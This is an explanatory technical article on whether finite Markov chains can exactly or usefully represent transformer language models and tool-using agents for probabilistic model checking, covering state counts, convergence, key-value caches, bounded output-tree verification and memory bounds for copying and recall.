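# Can finite Markov models represent long-context transformers and agents with memory?

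## Markov chains, language models, agents and three meanings of "capture"

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Engineers use Markov chains to verify systems that behave partly at random, from communication protocols to cardiac pacemakers. If the chain has finitely many states, software can compute the probability that the system ever fails, accounting for every possible run of the chain, including untested ones. Language models also produce text by a random process, one fragment at a time, and developers increasingly run them as agents that use software tools, write notes and read them back later. Applying these verification methods to language models and agents depends on whether a finite chain can represent them. The answer varies with what one takes as the state and what the chain has to reproduce.

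### States, labels and a worked example

*Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, defines a discrete-time Markov chain as a set of states, an initial state, a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and a labelling that attaches to each state the facts that hold there. For each state, the probabilities of leaving it or staying in it sum to 1. The running example is a robot on a grid of six cells, some of which carry the label "hazard" or "goal". Properties refer to the labels. For example, a safety engineer wants the probability of reaching any cell labelled "hazard".

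A smaller chain shows the calculation. Suppose that an agent is always in one of three states, with the labels "working", "done" and "failed". From "working" it stays at work with probability 0.90 in each step, finishes with probability 0.08 and fails with probability 0.02. The other two states lead only to themselves. Let x be the probability that an agent now at work ever fails. After one step the agent is either still working, in which case its probability of failing is x again, or done, in which case it is 0, or failed, in which case it is 1. So

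x = 0.90·x + 0.08·0 + 0.02·1,

which gives 0.10·x = 0.02 and x = 0.2. The Markov property enters at the words "x again". If the chance of failure depended on how long the agent had been at work, each length of time would need its own unknown, and one equation would not do.

The value 0.2 is the probability of failure over a run of any length, which is an unbounded property. A bounded property concerns only the first n steps. For example, the probability of failure within three steps is 0.02 + 0.90·0.02 + 0.90²·0.02 = 0.0542.

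A small change to the table can barely affect a bounded property while greatly changing an unbounded one. For example, one entry could be changed so that "done" leads back to "working", as it would for an agent that takes up a new task whenever it finishes the last. The three-step probability then rises only from 0.0542 to 0.0558. But the unbounded equation becomes x = 0.90·x + 0.08·x + 0.02, whose solution is x = 1, so the agent is certain to fail eventually.

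### What a model checker takes in and returns

A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this calculation for chains with thousands or millions of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the open-source checker Storm, describes the workflow. The user supplies a model and a property. The model is usually a short program, which the checker expands into an explicit list of states and transitions. The property is written in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "eventually", "always" and "within k steps". The checker then simplifies the model and solves a system of equations. If the property contains a threshold, such as "the probability of never visiting a hazard is at least 0.9", the checker returns yes or no. If the user asks for a number instead, it returns the probability to within a guaranteed precision.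 It can also produce diagnostic information, such as the best strategy in a model that includes choices.

The computation needed for all this grows polynomially with the number of states, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, so the size of the model decides what is feasible. The Storm tutorial models a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A reduced version has 90 states and the full game about 22,500. The tool finds them by following every transition from the initial state and comparing each new situation with those already on its list, until it finds no new ones. The user has to keep the model finite. If the state contains a counter or a list that can grow without limit, the search may never end, so the library caps the number of states. The user also has to make sure that any two situations the comparison treats as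 equal are the same in everything that matters later.

Both duties are awkward for a language model, since the obvious thing to put in its state is a text that keeps growing.

### How a transformer produces text

The transformer is the neural-network architecture behind most current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size at 10,000 to 100,000. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A separate procedure then draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

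Several settings control that procedure. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most probable tokens and a high value spreads it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so under plain sampling every finite string within the length limit, however harmful, has some chance of appearing, and any claim that it has probability zero is false. Top-k and top-p sampling set most of those probabilities to exactly zero. A verification result therefore applies to a model together with its sampling settings, and may not hold for the same model at another temperature.

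Attention is the operation that connects tokens inside the network. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then uses the results to weight an average of their values. Because no token draws on later ones, the keys and values of the existing text stay the same when a new token arrives, so software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. As long as the whole text fits in the model's context window, the tokens and the weights determine the contents of the cache, so it saves time without adding information. Either the text or the cache can therefore serve as the state.

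A model's context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can use at once. Suppose the window holds L tokens and the oldest token drops out whenever a new one arrives. Then, as Aboulalaâ shows, the next token depends only on the last L tokens, and the text is called a process of order L. The sliding window is a Markov chain, although the latest token alone is not, because the window's next content is its present content with the first token removed and a random one added at the end. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that any model which predicts token by token from a finite vocabulary and a finite window is equivalent to a finite Markov chain, whatever its internal architecture. The states are all the texts that fit into the window, far too many to list.

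### The agent loop

An agent wraps the model in a second loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result (the observation) to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message instead of another tool call.

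A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. Codex sends the entire conversation every time, so the prompt is the model's only input. When the prompt exceeds a set length, the software compacts it by replacing the conversation with a much shorter list of items that represents it. This shortens the text all at once, whereas a sliding window moves one token at a time. The compacted prompt still depends only on the previous prompt and chance, so compaction by itself preserves the Markov property.

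Files can hold part of an agent's state outside the prompt. Tool calls can change the machine on which the agent runs, and Bolin points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it leaves there. Tool calls are also enough for keeping notes, since one call can write a file and a later call can read it. Suppose two runs have identical prompts but different notes on disk. The model's next-token distribution is the same in both, but once it issues a call to read the notes, the runs receive different observations and diverge. The prompt is therefore a complete state for one call to the model but not for the agent, whose state must also include the files and anything else that can affect what a tool returns.

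### "Markov" as a claim about the chosen state

Whether a language model or an agent is Markov therefore depends on what we define as its state. Consider the sequence a, a, b, a, a, b, repeating forever. If the state is the last letter, the process is not Markov, because whether "a" or "b" follows an "a" depends on the letter before it. The process becomes Markov, and even deterministic, if the state is the last two letters: "ba" is followed by "a", "aa" by "b", and "ab" by "a".

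Any process passes the test if the state is large enough. For example, the state can be the whole history so far. The next history is then the present one plus a symbol, and the probability of each symbol depends only on the present history, which includes everything it could depend on. But a history never repeats and there are infinitely many possible histories, so the model checker's search for states would never end. The useful question is therefore how small the state can be while the claim remains true, or true enough.

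Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, faced this problem long before language models. Kaelbling's 1996 page *Finite-history-window Approach* describes basing decisions on recent observations as one way to restore the Markov property. One of the programs she mentions used a fixed-width window to balance a pole, and another varied the width to suit the situation.

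A more drastic step is abstraction, which merges many situations of the real system into one state of a smaller model. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this for agents by keeping a few facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and discarding the rest. It then estimates transition probabilities from counts in recorded runs. In one household task, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and moved from there to a state with the stove on 31 times, which gives a transition probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. The model is small enough to check very quickly. The counts alone don't show whether the merged process is still a Markov chain (in technical terms, whether the merging is lumpable).

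### Three meanings of "capture"

People who say that a finite chain captures a language model may have any of three things in mind.

Exact capture means that the chain gives the same distribution over all outputs as the real system, from every starting point. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Under exact capture, this distance is zero for runs of every length, so all properties of the output carry over, both bounded and unbounded. Zekri and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind.

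Predictive capture requires only a small average error on the next symbol. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL error for short. If p(v) is the true probability of the next symbol v in some context and q(v) is the model's probability, the error in that context is the sum over all v of p(v)·ln(p(v)/q(v)), measured in nats. The average error weights each context by how often it occurs. This is close to what developers minimise when they train a language model. Aboulalaâ shows that the standard training loss equals the divergence between the text corpus and the model up to a constant, and that the divergence over whole texts is the sum of the errors at each step.

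Property-preserving capture concerns one stated property. Checking that property on the chain must give the right result for the real system, or a result whose error can be bounded, but the chain may be wrong about nearly everything else.

The a, a, b sequence shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose a chain's state is the last letter, so that "a" is followed by "a" or "b" with probability ½ each, and "b" is always followed by "a". This chain does not capture the sequence exactly. Its KL error is ln 2 after an "a" and zero after a "b", which averages to about 0.46 nats, a poor score for a perfectly predictable sequence. Yet the chain gets some properties exactly right, since it gives "b" a long-run share of one third and never produces two b's in a row. It gets the property "never three a's in a row" wrong, because it eventually produces such a run with probability 1.

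A good predictive score does not guarantee a correct verdict either. Suppose a system never fails, and a model of it assigns failure a probability of one in a million at each step but is otherwise perfect. The KL error is about 0.000001 nats per step, which would probably be too small to detect experimentally. The model gives a probability of 0.9999 for "no failure within 100 steps" and 0 for "no failure ever", when the true probability of both is 1. Conversely, the three-state chain of working, done and failed could have exactly the right failure probability for some agent and be useless for predicting any word the agent writes.

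Model checkers need the property-preserving kind of capture, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) shows what this takes. Its tool builds a chain whose states are the possible continuations of one prompt. At each step, the tool follows the most probable tokens until they account for a share α of the probability or until it has k tokens, and it stops after L steps. The remaining probability at each step goes to a terminal state that represents all the continuations the tool did not follow. The model checker Storm then computes, for example, the probability p that the text becomes biased according to some automatic measure. If r is the total probability in these terminal states, then under plain sampling the true probability of biased text within L tokens lies between p and p + r, because the unexplored continuations might all be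 harmless or all be biased.

That is a sound statement about a bounded property, but it can be weak. Gross and colleagues use α = 0.9 as an example because the three most likely tokens of Google's Gemma model reach it on average. At that value, up to a tenth of the remaining probability is left out at each step. After ten tokens, r can be as large as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it can be larger still if the cap of k tokens applies before α is reached. A result of p = 0 then means that the most likely continuations are free of bias, but it doesn't show whether the others are.

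Less is known about agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They rate runtime monitoring (observing an agent while it acts) as the most mature way to enforce safety, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They report that no existing system gives a formally grounded guarantee that an agent's plan is safe over a whole task.

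## The exact finite chain over contexts and its size

Zekri and colleagues prove that language models are equivalent to finite Markov chains by explicitly constructing the exact chain, which lets us calculate its size.

### States and transitions

Zekri and colleagues take as states all strings of 1 to K tokens, where K is the length of the context window and the tokens come from a vocabulary of size T. At each step, the chain appends one token to the string and, if the string already had K tokens, drops the oldest. The model's next-token distribution gives the probabilities of these transitions, and all other transitions have probability zero. The prompt determines the initial state.

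Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. The states are the two strings of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, 14 in total. From "01" the chain can move to "010" or "011". From "011", which fills the window, it drops the leading 0 and moves to "110" or "111". It can't get from "0" to "10" in one step, because new tokens go only at the end. Each state has two successors, so 28 of the 196 entries in the transition table are non-zero.

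In general there are T + T^2 + … + T^K states, and nearly all of them are strings of full length. Each state has T successors, so the share of non-zero entries in the transition matrix is (T − 1)/(T^K − 1), which is one seventh in the example and practically zero for any real model.

Zekri and colleagues also filled in the 14-by-14 table for a trained network. They generated 40 binary digits by a rule that makes the next digit 0 if the last three have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd (this corrects an evident misprint in the paper). They trained a small GPT-style model on the resulting 37 examples, prompted it with every string of one to three digits, and recorded the probabilities it returned. The whole chain is small enough to fit on a page, and one can check any property of it.

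### How large the chain is

The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the window. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a 2,048-token window. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions in its chain at about 10^9632. Some current models have windows of a million tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 200,000^1,000,000 strings that fill such a window, or about 10^5,301,030.

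| Vocabulary (T) | Window (K) | States | Non-zero transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 4 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 50,257 (GPT-3) | 2,048 | about 10^9628 | about 10^9632 |
| 200,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10^5,301,030 | about 10^5,301,035 |

Model checkers work with thousands or millions of states. A window of one token would fit within that limit, but the softmax makes every transition possible, so the checker would have to store 40 billion transitions. A window of two tokens already has too many states, and faster computers won't close the gap.

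Estimating the table from recorded runs, as ProbGuard does for its small abstract chains, is also infeasible. Zekri and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed to learn a chain by counting grows roughly in proportion to its number of states. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so it contained almost none of the strings in the model's chain. The model can still assign probabilities after a string that wasn't in that text, because it computes them from its weights instead of looking them up. In one experiment, Zekri and colleagues put a sequence from an unfamiliar Markov chain into the prompt of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The model estimated the transition probabilities about as well as counting did when the chain had 3 states, and better when it had 700.

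A network's weights are therefore a compact description of the chain, and software can use them to compute any row of the table as needed. This is little help to a checker that has to visit every state, because the number of rows stays the same.

T^K is also only an upper limit on the number of states an exact chain needs. If the model ignored everything except the last ten tokens, strings that agree on those ten would give the same distribution over future tokens, and a chain of order 10 would be just as exact.

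### Convergence to a stationary distribution

A stationary distribution assigns each state a probability that doesn't change when the chain takes another step. Zekri and colleagues prove that their chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from every prompt.

The proof depends on the softmax giving every token a positive probability. Strings shorter than K are transient, meaning the chain leaves them and never returns, because the text only grows until the window is full. After that, the chain can get from any full string to any other in exactly K steps by producing the target one token at a time. In the binary example, it gets from "000" to "101" through "001" and "010". It can also stay at "000" for a step by producing another 0, so it can't be restricted to visiting certain strings only at, say, even steps. In a finite chain with these properties, the effect of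 the starting string on the probabilities of later strings fades to zero.

Their theorem also gives a rate. Let ε be the smallest probability of getting from one full string to another in exactly K steps. After n steps, for any n of at least K, the probability of being at a given string differs from its stationary probability by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete blocks of K steps.

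For a real model this bound is nearly useless, because ε is so small. The K-step probabilities from one string to all T^K full strings add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed T^−K. Each block of K steps therefore multiplies the bound by at least 1 − 2·T^−K, so it takes on the order of T^K blocks, or K·T^K steps, for the bound to become small. For GPT-3, bringing it down to 0.01 takes more than 10^9631 steps. Even a difference of 0.01 would be too large to be useful, since the stationary probabilities average about 10^−9628.

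The bound is loose even in the best case. If the binary model tosses a fair coin for each token, ε takes its maximum value of 1/8, and the prompt has no effect on the chain's state after three steps. The formula guarantees a difference below 0.01 only after 54 steps. Zekri and colleagues appear to use ε = 10^−6 for a plot that compares the toy model with three large language models. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, ε can't be that large for any window longer than one token.

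An upper bound on convergence time can be far above the actual time, so none of this proves that real models converge slowly. In the experiment with the trained binary model, convergence speed depended heavily on temperature. The chain converged in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

The stationary distribution, which Zekri and colleagues suggest as a proxy for the model's understanding of language, has two drawbacks for verification. First, a typical answer ends long before the window is full, so the chain spends the whole conversation in transient strings, which have stationary probability zero. Second, every string that fills the window has positive stationary probability, so a model that ran forever would eventually produce every string that fits in its window, including every harmful one. The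 property "never produces this string" therefore has probability 0 for every model, whether it produces the string every hour or once in 10^1000 years.

### Zero probabilities, greedy decoding and stop tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling violate the assumption that every token is possible. The process remains a Markov chain on the same states, but some full strings may be unreachable from others. Then ε is 0, the bound equals 1 for every n, and there may be several stationary distributions, in which case the long-run behaviour depends on the prompt.

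Under greedy decoding, each string has a single successor. There are finitely many strings, so a greedy run that never stops must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat from there forever. Aboulalaâ describes such loops in practice ("I see I see …") and attributes them to feedback in which each repetition makes the next more probable. The finite chain guarantees only that a loop comes within T^K steps, and the loops people observe start far sooner.

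The parity rule behind the binary example shows how the theorem's conclusion can fail. If a model followed the rule exactly, "000" and "111" would each lead to themselves, "010" and "101" would alternate, and the other four strings would form a cycle of length four. Each of these four groups has its own stationary distribution. Within the two longer cycles, the chain doesn't converge, because its position at every step depends on where the run began. Sampling at a very low temperature is close to greedy decoding, which probably explains why the trained model had still not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

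Stop tokens matter more for verification. Models emit a special token to end an answer, but the chain of Zekri and colleagues treats it like any other token and continues after it. Aboulalaâ makes it an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves, and calls a model "tight" if it reaches that state with probability 1. Under plain sampling, the stop token has a positive probability after every string. There are finitely many strings, so these probabilities have a minimum, δ > 0. The chance of still running after n steps is at most (1 − δ)^n, which tends to zero, so the model is tight. With top-k or top-p sampling, the model may not be tight, because the stop token can be excluded at every step of a loop.

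For a tight model, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on the stopped state, so it gives no information about what happens before the stop, which is the part that matters. "Never produces this string" now means "stops without having produced it", and its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the chain of working, done and failed. The stop token thus makes it meaningful again to ask whether a single answer will contain the string, but it does not reduce the number of states.

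### The key-value cache as part of the state

Software that runs a transformer keeps much more in memory than the text. For each token and each layer, the key-value cache holds a key and a value for each of several attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Every key or value consists of 128 numbers, and at the usual precision a number takes 2 bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes

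2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB, where the leading 2 counts the key and the value. The token itself is one of 128,256 possibilities, which about 17 bits can distinguish. The cache entry is roughly 60,000 times larger. For a full window of 131,072 tokens the cache occupies 16 GiB, while the text would fit into 272 KiB.

The cache is large, but it adds none to the T^K states as long as the software computes it from the text in the window using deterministic arithmetic.

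Once the window starts to slide, however, the software has to drop old tokens. Zekri and colleagues define this as truncating the input, so that the model receives only the last K tokens. To reproduce this exactly, the software has to recompute the cache from the remaining text whenever it drops a token. Otherwise the remaining entries still reflect the dropped token, because the software computed them while that token was visible. Recomputing thousands of entries for each new token takes a lot of computation. A common alternative, sliding-window attention, keeps the old entries and lets each layer attend to only a fixed number of the most recent ones.

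The cache then still holds information from dropped tokens. In a two-layer model where each token attends to itself and the two tokens before it, the second layer at token 5 uses its entries for tokens 3, 4 and 5. Its entry for token 3 comes from the first layer's output at that position, which drew on tokens 1, 2 and 3. The prediction after token 5 can therefore depend on token 1, which is outside the window of three. Each further layer extends the reach by two tokens.

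With N layers and a window of W tokens, a prediction can depend on the current token and the N·(W − 1) before it. For 32 layers and a window of 4,096, that is about 131,000 tokens. The attention mask lets each position see at most L earlier tokens, and Aboulalaâ infers from this that the process has order L. The inference is valid if the software recomputes everything from the last L tokens. If the software keeps the cache instead, two runs can agree on those tokens and still have different next-token distributions.

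The process is still a finite Markov chain, since the dependence ends after N·(W − 1) tokens. But its state has to be either the cache or a much longer stretch of text, and the exponent in the state count rises from 4,096 to about 131,000 in the example. The formula gives only the maximum reach, and the oldest tokens may have very little effect on a prediction, depending on the weights.

### Counting only the plausible continuations

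Most of the strings in the exact chain are gibberish that a model would almost never produce, so a more useful count might include only the strings it plausibly would. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) proposes a measure for this, the branching factor, and applies it to models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the length of the output. A model that always chose among five tokens with equal probability would have a branching factor of 5, however large its vocabulary.

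*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which extends the same work, reports that alignment tuning, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, sharply concentrates probability early in the output. When the model reasons in writing before it answers, the concentration extends to later positions. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea outside verification, arguing that the amount of data needed to teach a model new words depends on the effective branching factor of the language and so does not grow exponentially with vocabulary size.

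If the branching factor is B, there are roughly B^n plausible outputs of n tokens. This count depends on the branching factor instead of the vocabulary size, and on the length of the answer instead of the length of the window, but it still grows exponentially with n. With B = 2, an answer of 100 tokens has about 10^30 plausible versions. With B = 1.2, it has about 83 million, which a computer could perhaps enumerate, but an answer of 1,000 tokens has about 10^79.

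The implausible outputs also can't be ignored, because safety engineers are often looking for rare failures. Each such output is unlikely, but together they are common. If the tail of unlikely tokens holds 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance that 500 sampled tokens include at least one from the tail is 1 − 0.97^500, which is practically 1. Nearly every long answer would therefore leave the plausible set somewhere. Most of these departures are probably harmless, but a calculation that covers only the plausible outputs gives no information about them.

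Top-p sampling, by contrast, deletes the tail. A tree of the remaining tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, represents the deployed model exactly.

### Searching a bounded tree of outputs

A tree of this kind starts from one prompt and branches at every token. It never merges two texts, so it does not use the fact that the full chain is finite, and its size depends on how far the search goes. LLMCHECKER, a tool by Gross and colleagues, builds the simplest version. The settings described earlier limit its tree: the share α of the probability, the cap of k tokens per step and the depth L. A scoring program gives each text a whole number that rates, for instance, its sentiment, readability or similarity to a protected text, and the model checker uses these numbers.

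To stay close to the original model, Gross and colleagues did not rescale the probabilities after cutting off the tail. Their results therefore describe plain sampling at temperature 1, except for whatever the tree leaves out.

They tested six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma, on short prompts and at depths of 2 to 10 tokens. The largest trees came from testing whether Mistral would continue "The player won because" with male or female terms. With α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, the tree had about 260,000 states, compared with about 3 × 10^22 possible strings of five tokens over a vocabulary of 32,000. Encoding it took 6.4 hours, and building and checking the model took another 7.2. The probability was 0.0365 for text that leans male and 0.0030 for text that leans female.

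These figures are lower bounds, and with α = 0.8 the tree may cover as little as 33% of the probability after five steps. The true probability of male-leaning text could then be as high as about 0.71, and the comparison between male and female terms could reverse. To compare readability over ten tokens, Gross and colleagues lowered α to 0.6 and k to 3. Those settings kept the trees below 21,000 states but can leave more than 99% of the probability unexplored.

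Gross and colleagues ran the gender check for Gemma 2B at depth 2, with α = 0.9, once with practically no cap on the number of tokens and once with a cap of nine. The cap reduced the state count roughly twentyfold, from 9,637 to 499, and changed the result from 0.005 to 0.004. The smaller tree therefore lost about a fifth of the probability they were trying to measure, after only two tokens.

Using a fixed share at each step also wastes computation, because the tool may explore the successors of a very improbable text while cutting off a more probable one elsewhere in the tree. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by ranking all the texts it has not yet processed by their total probability and taking the most probable one at each step. If that text is incomplete, the program runs the language model once and adds every possible next token to the tree. If it is complete,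 a separate program checks whether it satisfies the property.

The total probability of the texts found to satisfy the property is a lower bound on the true probability. Adding the probability of the texts still undecided gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search, and continuing it never widens the gap between them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order can settle every text with probability above a chosen tolerance in fewer runs of the model.

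With a tolerance of ε (a different quantity from the ε of the convergence theorem), such a search requires at most L/ε runs of the model for an answer of up to L tokens, regardless of how many strings the exact chain has. Texts of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε.

How much the search can settle depends on the branching factor B. If the probability of a typical text falls by a factor of B with each token, it drops below ε after about ln(1/ε)/ln B tokens. For a tolerance ε of one in a million, that is about 20 tokens when B = 2 and 76 when B = 1.2. If typical answers are longer, the search ends before completing them, and the two bounds may stay close to 0 and 1. The search does better when no later token can undo a violation, as with a banned word, because it can settle a branch as soon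 as the word appears. Wadhwa and colleagues include an optimization for properties of this type.

It is also much easier to prove a model unsafe than to prove it safe. Suppose a developer tolerates violations in at most 1% of answers. To show that a prompt breaks this limit, a search only has to find violating answers with a combined probability above 1%. To show that the prompt meets the limit, it has to find acceptable answers with a combined probability of at least 99%. The main result from Wadhwa and colleagues is about proving prompts unsafe, the easier task. In tests of privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language on five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, their program certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model.

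Each tree covers a single prompt, and small changes in wording can matter. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms and found a considerably higher probability of male-leaning text after "athlete" and "champ" than after "contestant" and "jock". Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled adversarial contexts from a distribution and checked each one. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in that distribution were risky, for every model and task they tested. The bounds on the model's answers are mathematically exact within each context, but extending the result from the sample to the whole distribution relies on statistical inference. Both results cover only one answer, and what a bounded check implies for longer runs depends on how errors accumulate.

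## How much state copying and in-context learning need

An exact chain can have fewer than T^K states if it merges strings that lead to the same distribution over future text. How many fewer depends on what the model does with its context. Almost no merging is possible if the model can repeat a long text word for word, but a modest set of counts may be enough if it only estimates a few probabilities from the text.

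### The copying bound

In the copying task in *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), a machine reads a string of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols, then a marker that means "copy", and has to output the string. The machine has a finite set of S states, a rule that computes the next state from the present state and the incoming symbol, and a rule that computes the output from the state. The paper limits the number of states, but not the number of weights or the amount of computation.

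Once the machine has read the marker, all it has left of the string is its state. Each state leads to one fixed output, because every symbol the machine outputs becomes its next input. The machine can therefore produce at most S different outputs, and it copies at most S of the D^L possible strings correctly. If all strings are equally likely,

probability of an error ≥ 1 − S/D^L.

Jelassi and colleagues state a strict inequality, but equality can occur because a one-state machine that always outputs a row of a's gets exactly one string right.

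Randomness does not raise this limit. If the machine draws all its random numbers before the string arrives, it is deterministic for each possible draw and copies at most S of the D^L strings. Its average success rate over the draws is therefore also at most S/D^L.

Suppose the machine has a million states and has to copy 20 random letters from an alphabet of 26. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so it succeeds with probability at most 5 × 10^−23. It can copy four letters, because a register that holds the last four letters has only 456,976 states. The machine outputs the oldest letter, writes it back at the other end and repeats. With five letters, it can copy at most 8.4% of the strings.

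The same argument limits how far anyone can shrink a transformer's exact chain. If the chain merges two prompts into one state, both prompts produce the same distribution over outputs, so the model can't reliably copy both. A model with GPT-3's vocabulary that reliably copies any sequence of 1,000 tokens therefore needs at least about 10^4701 states. That is far fewer than the full chain's 10^9628, but no more useful to a model checker, even though each state takes only about 2 kilobytes to store (1,000 tokens at 15.6 bits each).

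Ordinary text is easier to copy than random strings. A machine with S states can copy at most S strings, so its success rate can be as high as the combined probability of the S most probable ones. But there are far too many plausible 1,000-token texts to enumerate.

A transformer can copy strings despite the bound on finite-state models because its state grows as it reads. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that takes the last n tokens it has produced, finds the same n tokens in the source and outputs the token that follows them there. The method fails only if the source contains the same n tokens twice. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D tokens, the probability of this is below L²/D^n, or about 5 in a million with 26 letters, 1,000 positions and n = 8. The size of the network grows only with the logarithm of L, while its key-value cache grows in proportion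 to L. Jelassi and colleagues note that this memory use is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Looking up a single symbol

Answering one question about an input can need as much memory as copying the whole input. An example is the index lookup task in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024). The model reads N symbols and then a number p, and has to output the symbol at position p.

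They prove that a recurrent model whose state consists of m numbers of b bits each needs m·b ≥ N. In the proof, Alice has the string and Bob has the position. Alice runs the model on the string and sends Bob the final state. Bob then gives the model the position and reads off the answer. By a known theorem about communication, the state Alice sends must have about N bits.

A machine that never errs needs a separate state for each of the 2^N binary strings of length N. Any two of these strings differ at some position. If both led to the same state, the machine would give the same answer about that position for both, and one answer would be wrong.

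A one-layer transformer can do the task with a width that grows only with log N. Bhattamishra and colleagues give each position a vector nearly orthogonal to the others, so that the query for position p puts at least three quarters of the attention on the token at p. Again, the transformer keeps all N tokens available.

The machine needs D^N states because it reads the string before it learns the position. If it learns the position first, it can count down to that position, store one symbol and ignore the rest, which takes about N + D states. Jelassi and colleagues tested a similar pair of tasks, in which small trained models had to find a given sequence of tokens in a string and output what follows it. Models with a fixed-size state did badly on long strings when the sequence was given after the string, but when it was given before, they worked perfectly on strings longer than any in their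 training.

This is one reason a chain that preserves only a single property can be much smaller than an exact one. The verifier knows in advance which property it must check and can discard information unrelated to it, provided the system's later behaviour doesn't depend on that information.

Some tasks need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. One is checking whether brackets match when they nest only to a fixed maximum depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a recurrent model of constant size can do this, while a one-layer transformer has to grow in proportion to the input length.

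### From fixed-state models to hybrids

Mamba, one of the leading language models with a fixed-size state in 2024, updates a set of numbers at each token instead of keeping a cache. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The larger ones also had enough bits in their state to store the strings they failed to copy, so the counting bound doesn't explain those failures.

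Later work on linear attention, a family of fixed-state methods that includes close relatives of Mamba, gives a better explanation. Ordinary attention, called softmax attention in this literature, stores a key k and a value v for every token. Linear attention adds the product of each key and value to a single matrix,

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t·v_tᵀ,

and multiplies this matrix by a query to read from it. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, but the stored pairs interfere with one another as their number grows. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) blames the fixed state for the poorer recall of such models.

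Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much the matrix can hold. A layer with a state of s numbers learned to recall about s/32 key-value pairs, almost regardless of how many weights it had. They also trained a layer only on copying, with a state of roughly 130,000 numbers, the same size as in one layer of their language models. It predicted about 3,700 of 4,096 random tokens correctly. That is about 0.4 bits of copied text per number in the state, while a 16-bit number could hold up to 16. Trained layers thus have a limit proportional to the size of the state, like the counting bound, but much lower.

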